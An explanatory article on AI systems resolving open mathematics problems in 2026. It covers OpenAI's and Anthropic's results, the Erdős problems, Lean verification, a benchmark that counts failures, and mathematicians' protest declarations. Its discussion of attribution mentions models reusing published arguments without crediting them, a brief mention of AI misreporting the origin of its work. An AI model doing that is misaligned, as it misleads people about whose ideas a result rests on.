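# The mathematicians' protest against AI companies in 2026 and the 372 results behind the headlines

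## What the November 2026 report said, and what its two numbers count

In 2026 AI systems began answering questions that professional mathematicians had worked on for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, announced a series of these answers. Many mathematicians objected, more to how the companies obtained and published the answers than to the answers themselves, and several thousand people signed public statements.

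A report in November 2026 summed up the year by saying that AI had solved 372 open mathematics problems and that more than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a protest. Both numbers have some basis, but neither means quite what it appears to mean. The protest also probably came before the solutions, though putting the two numbers side by side suggests that it was a response to them.

Who first published the report is unclear, though its two numbers are easier to trace. Two Russian stories from the end of the month are possible leads. AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ* (2026) ("Mathematicians find themselves in a difficult position because of AI") came out on 28 November and relayed a Financial Times story about neural networks coping with problems that had occupied scientists for decades. A day later, RuNews24.ru's *Решают задачи тысячелетия за считаные месяцы* (2026)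 ("They solve Millennium problems in a matter of months") reported a revolt among leading mathematicians. Neither story has either number in its headline or summary, so their connection to the report is a guess.

### The 372

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing website GitHub. The company sorted related manuscripts into 372 groups, which it calls result families, with an average of about two manuscripts each. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not give the number of families, but the press reported it within two days. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relayed the company's description of 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems". Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math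 problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Whether a result resolves a problem or only makes progress on it can depend on how the problem is worded. The result that drew the most attention was a proof, in the October release, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out all lie exactly on one line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that none of those zeros lie in a strip at the edge of the region where they could be. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, called the proof the most important result in its field for a hundred years. It can fairly be described as solving one problem or as making progress on another that was still open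 at the time. A count that includes both solutions and progress will be larger than a count of solutions alone.

The qualification was soon dropped. By 16 October, 新浪网's *OpenAI 一次性砸出722篇数学论文，炸了数学界？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, was saying that the 722 papers covered "372 open problems". That could easily become "AI solved 372 open problems", and then "AI solved 372 open problems in 2026". It is unclear whether the November report arrived at its claim this way.

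That second step is the worse mistake, because 372 counts only what OpenAI released on one day, not a total for the year. It excludes the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, which are listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI's solution in early September of a famous problem about the flow of fluids. It also excludes everything from Anthropic. A full count for 2026 could therefore be higher than 372, or a good deal lower if it included only complete solutions to problems that people had seriously tried to solve. On 2 December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put the number of open problems solved in recent months, by AI alone or by people with heavy AI help, at "dozens". That figure and OpenAI's can both be right, since they count different things.

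### The 8,000

Mathematicians signed several statements about AI in 2026, and the November number could in principle belong to any of them.

The best fit is a declaration published on 11 September by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the text on his blog and invited others to sign. His post, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), links to the website that collects signatures. Five days later, the French site Next published *L'IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (Manach, 2026), whose headline already referred to "thousands of mathematicians". By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, so it needed fewer than 1,000 more to pass 8,000 by November.

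The main alternative is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June, which the International Mathematical Union, the worldwide association of national mathematical societies, has endorsed. It grew more slowly. In the summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* put the count at more than 3,000. One version of the declaration's *Signatories* page has 4,443 names and a longer version has 4,487, so it would have to grow by more than three quarters to reach 8,000. Its content is also a poorer match, because it asks for action on the challenges that AI poses within mathematical research, whereas the Fields medallists direct their criticism at AI companies.

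A third statement has far too few signatories. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president asking for an AI "emergency" to be declared. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that another 500 or so mathematicians later endorsed the letter.

The 8,000 most likely refers to the September declaration, but no public count of 8,000 or more has surfaced to confirm this.

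If it is correct, though, it changes the meaning of the headline. If the November count was between 8,000 and 9,000, at least three quarters of those people had signed by 18 September, eighteen days before OpenAI published the 372 result families in October. They cannot have been protesting against those results, because nobody outside the company had seen them. They had seen the fluid-flow solution, which came out a week before the declaration, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

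Anyone may sign these lists, so it is also safer to say that the September list has more than 8,000 signatures than that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed it. Most people on the Leiden list are academic mathematicians or doctoral students, but it also includes a high-school teacher, a linguist, the founder of a start-up and the president of Austria's science fund. Some entries have a researcher's identification number or a verified email address, and others have neither. A signature does not necessarily mean agreement with every line, as one signatory wrote that they did not accept every detail but welcomed the general spirit.

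### Problems, proofs and credit

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof or a counterexample. It is often a conjecture, a statement that somebody has proposed as true but has not been able to prove.

A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points to the statement being proved and leaves no case out. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair of even numbers. Testing a billion pairs would leave others unchecked, which is why mathematicians do not accept examples, however many, in place of a proof.

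To refute a conjecture, on the other hand, one example is enough. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. The guess stood for almost two centuries. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

It disproved the conjecture, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it. Most answers to open problems are much harder to check. A research proof may run to a hundred pages, skip steps that specialists find routine, and depend on dozens of earlier papers.

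The traditional check is refereeing. An author sends a paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, to read it closely. This can take months, sometimes years. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles needed another year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to get around it. The journal published the finished proof in 1995. But referees can also miss errors, and the system depends on having enough willing experts, so a release of 722 manuscripts in one day puts some strain on it.

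Credit for a result generally goes to whoever proves it first, and authors must cite the earlier work they build on. Careers depend on this. In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) call it an "ownership culture" built around priority and publication records, and want the profession to move away from it. Among other changes, they want universities to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability when hiring.

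Most mathematicians earn a university salary for teaching, supervising doctoral students and doing research, and are not paid per theorem. Their research is meant to do more than settle whether statements are true or false. Tao and the other medallists describe famous problems as landmarks that help mathematicians judge how well they understand their field. A solution normally brings a new idea, which other mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying until it fits into a textbook. Supervisors give students problems largely so that they become more skilled by working on them. If a machine solves a student's problem overnight, the theorem is proved but the student misses the training, and much of the later argument is about that difference.

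The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to mathematicians under 40. Newspapers often call it the Nobel Prize of mathematics, a field that has no Nobel Prize. The 25 signatories of September won theirs between 1978 and 2026. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a nonprofit foundation, offered a million dollars each in 2000. They include the Riemann hypothesis and the question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's model answered in September. Before 2026, only Grigori Perelman had solved one of the seven. He proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s and turned down the money.

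### Lean, and what a computer can check

There is now a second way to check a proof, and AI companies rely on it heavily. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalisation. Here is the theorem about even numbers in Lean:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
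    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They introduce two whole numbers, `a` and `b` (`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on). The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `ha` is the assumption that `a` is twice some number `m`, and `hb` is the same assumption about `b` and `n`. The claim, which follows the colon, is that there is a number `k` such that `a + b` is twice `k`.

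The proof starts after `by`. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers `m` and `n` out of the assumptions so that the proof can use them. The last line gives `m + n` as the required `k`, then calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that `a + b` equals `2 * (m + n)`. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program that only applies the rules of logic, then checks the whole argument, regardless of who wrote it, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. If the last line had `m` instead of `m + n`, Lean would reject the proof.

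But the computer checks the proof against the statement as written, and has no access to what the writer meant. Suppose someone changes the claim so that `k` may be a fraction:

```lean
∃ k : Rat, (a : Rat) + b = 2 * k
```

The statement now holds for any two whole numbers, because half of any whole number can be written as a fraction. For example, 1 + 2 = 3, and 3 is twice 3/2. Lean would accept a correct proof of this theorem, which still looks like a statement about even numbers but has nothing to do with evenness. The slip is easy to spot in a six-line example, but the statement of a research problem may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a slip in any of them can turn a hard question into a trivial one.

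A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and its definitions and confirm that they express the intended problem. That person should also check for gaps in the proof and added assumptions. (Lean has a command, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof; the file still runs, with a warning.) This is much less work than refereeing a hundred pages, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

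Lean cannot check whether a problem was really open, whether the key idea came from somebody else's paper, or whether the result is worth knowing. A formal proof also doesn't come with an easy-to-follow explanation of why the theorem is true. OpenAI published Lean versions of "many" of the proofs in the October release and promised more, so at first people had to check the rest without Lean.

### June to November 2026

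- **2 June:** Participants in a workshop at Leiden, in the Netherlands, publish the Leiden Declaration, a joint statement that, according to Scientific American, they modelled on earlier documents about open science and data management.
- **1 August:** OpenAI announces results on ten problems. Math Scholar notes that three of them go back to Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician known for posing hundreds of problems.
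- **Early September:** OpenAI announces its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.
- **11 September:** Twenty-five Fields medallists publish their declaration and invite signatures.
- **18 September:** The declaration has more than 7,000 signatures.
- **6 October:** OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts in 372 result families.
- **26 October:** OpenAI releases a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem.
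- **29 October:** The Royal Society holds a meeting on mathematics in the age of AI. Luckhurst counts about 300 people in the room and 700 online.
- **20 November:** Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proves the Riemann hypothesis, by djbinder's dating.

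## AI begins to solve open problems, October 2025 to August 2026

### The false start of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. In fact GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing publications. Weil later deleted the post.

The ten problems were on erdosproblems.com, a website that Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started in 2023 to track the questions Erdős had posed across more than a thousand papers. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported that Bloom replied to Weil's post by calling it "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, so somebody else might well have published one.

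The search behind the post began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician who used to hunt for forgotten solutions with Google, tried ChatGPT instead and got a reference to one. According to Scientific American, he then teamed up with Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work for OpenAI, and they found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11. Sellke had accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. That is a little unfair, since Sawhney and Sellke had asked for references and got them, and the mistake was in Weil's summary.

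Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) follows Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that another problem on the list, number 397, had appeared on a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

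Mathematicians therefore had good reason to be wary. Even when a proof was correct, someone still had to search the literature. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a result that held up better, a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro of Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. They had noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that the problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make it seem easier than it was. Barreto then checked the proof formally with Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic. The mathematician Carl Pomerance later showed in a short note that the methods of his 2014 paper also solve the problem, although nobody had written that solution down before.

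### Counting AI's contributions

Terence Tao hosted a public wiki page that listed AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separated full solutions from partial results and recorded how much people had helped and whether a similar result had already been published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds up the entries to 30 June 2026, when the updates stopped, and gives two slightly different counts for each category.

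| Type of contribution | Counts to 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable publication found | 57 and 61 |
| AI result alongside existing literature | 24 and 25 |
| AI result building on existing literature | 37 and 38 |
| People and AI working together | 116 and 132 |

These counts include partial results, so they are not totals of solved problems. The page had separate categories for literature searches like those in October and for formalisation, and each had more entries than the first row of the table.

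In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using AI to work through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The team's paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery* (2026), concluded that the problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". It also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reuses a published argument without crediting it.

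In May a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and two remain open because the agent settled only parts or variants of them. Four is therefore also a fair count, though the proofs contain no errors.

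The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that only one to two per cent of attempts succeeded, mainly on the easier problems, according to a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled. Bloom was also surprised that most of the new results in the first months of 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, rather than from the companies, which had stronger internal ones.

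Erdős problems make up a large share of the early successes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which surveys papers reporting open problems solved with AI, tabulates 50 cases, 14 of them explicitly connected with Erdős. This is partly because most of his questions are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models had done best so far. It also helped that Bloom had collected them all in one place and cleaned up the statements, so anyone with a model to test could work down the list.

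### The unit-distance problem

The first result to impress specialists came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946.

When n points are placed on a flat sheet of paper, some pairs may lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős wanted to know how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as n increases. For example, four points at the corners of a square with side 1 give four pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond until its shorter diagonal also has length 1 gives five. Six is impossible because four points in a plane cannot all be the same distance from one another.

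A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n. A finer grid can have more. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point away from the edge has partners at distance 1 that are five steps away along its row or column, and others that are three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each such point has 12 partners in total, so the grid has about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36 partners, and the grid has about 18n pairs.

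Erdős used finer and finer spacings as n increased, and reached

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n also increases, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1. He conjectured that every arrangement is subject to the same limit: for any fixed exponent above 1, say 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs eventually falls below n^1.01. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the number is at most a constant times n^(4/3). Neither side of that gap had moved much since.

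OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, it constructed n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points of the rescaled grid are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. The model replaced this number system with larger ones, called number fields. The whole numbers of such a field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and each lattice point projects to a point in the ordinary plane. Certain steps from one lattice point to another project to steps of length exactly 1.

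The proof then uses all the lattice points in a bounded region. From any point far enough inside the region, each of these special steps leads to another point in the region, and the shadows of the two points are one unit apart. More special steps therefore give each inner point more partners. With the right number fields, the average number of partners grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of points, n, also grows exponentially, so the average number of partners grows at least as fast as n^δ, where δ is fixed. To show that suitable fields exist in ever higher dimensions, the proof uses a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s. Number theorists knew the theory well, but nobody had successfully applied it to this problem.

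The original proof gave no value for δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the argument and obtained a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. In the same month, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014. The true exponent therefore lies between 1.014 and 1.333. Sawin also records that at OpenAI, Lijie Chen used the model, and Sellke and Sawhney, who had carried out the October literature search, verified its proof.

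Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper. In April he had put the unit-distance problem on his list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems", partly because the easy AI successes had led some people to think all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

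Another of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would without hesitation have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He had first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. To him, a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

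Bloom's account of why people had missed the construction gives that distinction some support. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove something that Erdős and most specialists believed, explore other number fields in the process, and know enough of the relevant theory to complete the construction. The model had the knowledge and lost little by trying approaches that failed. Bloom thought the result had taught mathematicians something about the problem, though probably less than a proof would have. Gowers predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that could not be explained away as easier than they had looked, so he did not expect the distinction to be a comfort for long. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first from autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved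 a famous math problem* (2026).

The nine mathematicians checked the model's 18-page proof by reading it. Formal versions followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one with 14,831 lines of Lean that takes two older theorems as given. Another ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known result from first principles, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

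OpenAI was not alone for long. On 19 July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found it. (The conjecture is, roughly, that if a polynomial map passes a simple test for being reversible near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere.)

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. They span group theory, operator algebras, extremal combinatorics, high-dimensional geometry, error-correcting codes, lattice-based cryptography, and the difficulty of arithmetic and quantum computations.

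Only some of the ten results completely solve a problem. Astra showed that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. (A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as we like.) It also disproved Alain Connes's conjecture that, within a restricted class of groups, an algebraic object called the von Neumann algebra always determines which group it came from. Other results only narrow the possibilities. The one on sphere packing gives a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, but doesn't determine the maximum density.

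Erdős Problem 183 can be described using guests at a party, where every two guests are joined by a line in one of k colours. If there are enough guests, three of them must form a triangle with all its sides the same colour. This takes three guests with one colour, six with two, and 17 with three. The exact number for four colours is unknown. The problem is to determine how quickly the number of guests needed grows as k increases.

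It grows at least as fast as the powers of 2. If a party has no one-coloured triangle, we can make a second copy of it and draw all the lines between the copies in a new colour. Any triangle with corners in both copies has two sides in the new colour and one side, within a single copy, in an old colour, so the combined party has no one-coloured triangle either. Each extra colour therefore allows at least twice as many guests, and k colours allow at least 2^k.

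Mathematicians had since replaced the 2 with larger constants. They also had an upper limit of about e times k factorial (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k), which grows faster than the powers of any constant. They did not know whether the true number does too. Astra proved that it does, so for any constant c, the number exceeds c^k once there are enough colours.

People at OpenAI used the same model to turn its arguments into a 249-page manuscript. The model then wrote a Lean certificate for each result, with no step left unproved. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs being correct but did not claim to have thought of them. In its view, putting human names on an AI system's arguments would misrepresent how they came about.

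Reports of the cost differ. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. But OpenAI's own page gives roughly $2,000 as the *total* cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions to "these problems", or about $200 per result. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge.

The figure also does not cover the project's full cost. OpenAI calculated it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, and Astra's own prices later turned out to be about twice as high. The figure includes finding the solutions but not writing the manuscript or the Lean certificates, and it also seems to exclude every problem on which Astra failed. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not disclose how many other problems it had tried. Willison noticed this omission the same day and also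 wanted to see the prompts, which OpenAI had not published. Similarly, in May OpenAI reported how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing, but not how they had done on the rest of the collection the problem came from.

### A benchmark that counts the failures

Tao raised the problem, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody outside them can work out a success rate. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tried to provide one.

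Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. He admits that the choice leans towards his own tastes.

Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the AI system has to prove either the statement or its negation. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program then checks that the system has proved the original statement or its negation, without altered definitions or extra assumptions.

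Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One was Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. Astra also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom call that proof "surprisingly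 short and elegant". These attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts on other problems in the set produced nothing.

Including failures, a solution on the benchmark costs about $10,000 on average, fifty times the roughly $200 per result that OpenAI's August figure implies. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but leaving out failures probably explains a good part of the gap.

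The Lean requirement probably explains some of it too. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, so the 3 per cent may well understate its mathematical ability. The unit-distance disproof, one of the year's most admired results, would presumably have scored zero on the benchmark if it had required anything like 1.2 million lines of Lean on a $300 budget.

The scores also soon went out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release.

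## The Leiden Declaration, June 2026

On 2 June 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The timing made it look like a reaction to the announcement. In his blog post *"There's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris complained about a newspaper article, "Mathematical AI Panic", which suggested that the signatories were nervous because AI had just settled several conjectures. *Science* had called the declaration a "public cry for help".

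Harris, one of the 16, had announced the drafting project on 28 October 2025, according to his post of 2 June on Silicon Reckoner (2026). That was nearly seven months before the unit-distance result. Bryna Kra, another member and a former president of the American Mathematical Society, also rejected the phrase "cry for help". HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* quotes her as calling the declaration a wake-up call.

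### Eight months of drafting

The idea came from a workshop at Leiden University's Lorentz Center in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen of them then formed a working group under Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology. The group included Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who studies AI, although Gizmodo described them as 16 mathematicians.

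The group spent eight months writing the 11-page declaration. Ochigame told Sloman that no other text of that length had involved so much debate (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026). According to Harris, the members' relations to AI varied enormously. The group also asked outsiders to comment on an early draft, and Tao (2026) was among those who replied.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration on the day it appeared. Christoph Sorger, its secretary general, announced this to the member organisations in a short letter, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and gave his reasons in an editorial in *IMU News 137* (2026). He considered two risks especially important. Unequal access to AI could widen the gaps between countries, universities and even colleagues in the same department, and some topics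 could become fashionable simply because AI tools work well on them.

The public endorsement does not bind anyone. In his letter, Sorger asked the member organisations only to read the editorial, in which he wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. In July, delegates from 66 countries met for the union's General Assembly. The summary of their main decisions in the July newsletter of the IMU (2026) covers elections, a new medal, the budget and contacts between mathematicians of different countries, but not AI.

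### Five values and the threats to them

The working group names five values that it considers characteristic of mathematical research, and argues that AI threatens each of them.

A proof should make us certain that a statement is true and help us understand why. AI systems can produce arguments that look right but are wrong, and Sloman reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. The group sees a similar danger in formal proofs, where the statement the computer checked may not be the intended one. This happened with two of the Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's agent worked on in May.

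Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign the declaration, and explained why in July in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He writes that unreliable proofs already worried him less than they had in September, partly because the best models made fewer things up. He had also just used Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean. That is impressive, but someone who cannot read Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the paper.

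**Attribution.** Named people take credit for a result and are responsible for its correctness. But models often reproduce ideas from papers they were trained on without citing them. With Erdős Problem 728, for example, it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 drew on Carl Pomerance's 2014 paper. The group adds that developers obtained much of the training material by exploiting licences written before anyone had AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

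Bachman writes in *The Leiden Declaration* that better citations from the models would only partly solve this. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the earlier results that those depend on. As AI supplies more of the intermediate steps, human work will be further removed from new results, until nobody cites it. Bachman, a mathematician himself, thinks the field may have to accept this in exchange for faster progress.

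**Verification.** Anyone with the right training should be able to check an argument without secret knowledge or special equipment. The threat the group pairs with this value is mainly about access. If jobs and grants start to depend on results obtained with AI, researchers who cannot get the best systems, or refuse to use them, will be at a disadvantage. Ochigame's example was the unit-distance disproof, which anyone can read but which OpenAI found with an internal model that outsiders could not use. He also criticised how little the company had disclosed about its methods and use of resources.

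Mathematicians judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance. Companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts before outsiders can assess them. The group says this leads to reports that exaggerate the machine's part and neglect the earlier human work. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but Sloman notes that a peer-reviewed account of the methods took more than a year to appear. Gowers considers hype one of the less serious problems, because plenty of people publicly correct it.

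**Autonomy and understanding.** Research produces theorems and also people who understand the subject, and those people decide which questions to ask next. The group fears that companies will steer research towards whatever AI can handle, and that some of this understanding will be lost to automation. The rush to the Erdős problems on Bloom's website suggests that the first fear is plausible.

Gowers doubts that companies could make mathematicians care about dull results. In his experience, when mathematicians say that a system can do one thing but not another, the company feels challenged to do the other. He takes the loss of understanding much more seriously. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, he writes, all the papers would survive but it would take decades to revive the subject. AI could have a similar effect by removing people's motivation to spend years becoming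 experts, leaving a much larger literature that hardly anyone understands.

The group also explains why companies that sell general-purpose AI care about mathematics. With automatic proof checking, a company can generate huge numbers of problems, let a model attempt them, and train it on the results. Companies hope the model will then reason better about other things too. The declaration also discusses warfare, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy because the group worries that mathematicians are helping to build systems that others will use for these purposes. Bachman finds the passage one-sided because it omits the benefits of AI. He also points out that Anthropic had been in conflict with the US Defense Department over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

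### What the group asks for

The declaration has eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. The part about companies has fewer requests and mostly describes the situation.

| Addressed to | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Individual mathematicians | Disclose AI and other software in a section of each paper; take full responsibility for correctness and citations; state openly where proper attribution is impossible |
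| Organisations and funders | Insist on peer review; set standards for AI results, such as a human description of the central arguments; offer legal help to members who work with companies; support laboratories independent of industry |
| Governments | Consult experts instead of relying on press releases; protect authors' rights; regulate the AI industry; pay for public computing resources |
| Companies and their academic partners | Meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues; let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy |

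The group asks mathematicians to consider whether to use AI tools at all, and whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, but it does not call for a ban, as Leiden University (2026) pointed out when the declaration appeared. The group also suggests that protecting the five values may be worth a delay in results. Its strictest demand is that nobody should use mathematicians' work as training data without their consent.

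Gowers agrees with almost all the advice to individuals, but thinks the demand about training data suits a time when mathematicians published mainly in journals. Nearly all of them now post their papers freely online first. He also asks which of an author's rights a company infringes by training a model on a paper, since mathematicians are usually delighted when another person learns from their work. One possible answer is that some authors do not want to help machines become better at mathematics, perhaps because the same ability could make the machines dangerous in other areas. Gowers grants that people might reasonably hold this view, but thinks the declaration should discuss it more.

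He is also unsure what the group means by "Affirm the humanity of authorship", its recommendation that credit should go only to people. Nobody has credited a human with the unit-distance solution, and he thinks nobody should. In future, he would give most of the credit for an AI proof to whoever explains it so that others can learn from it, rather than whoever typed the prompt.

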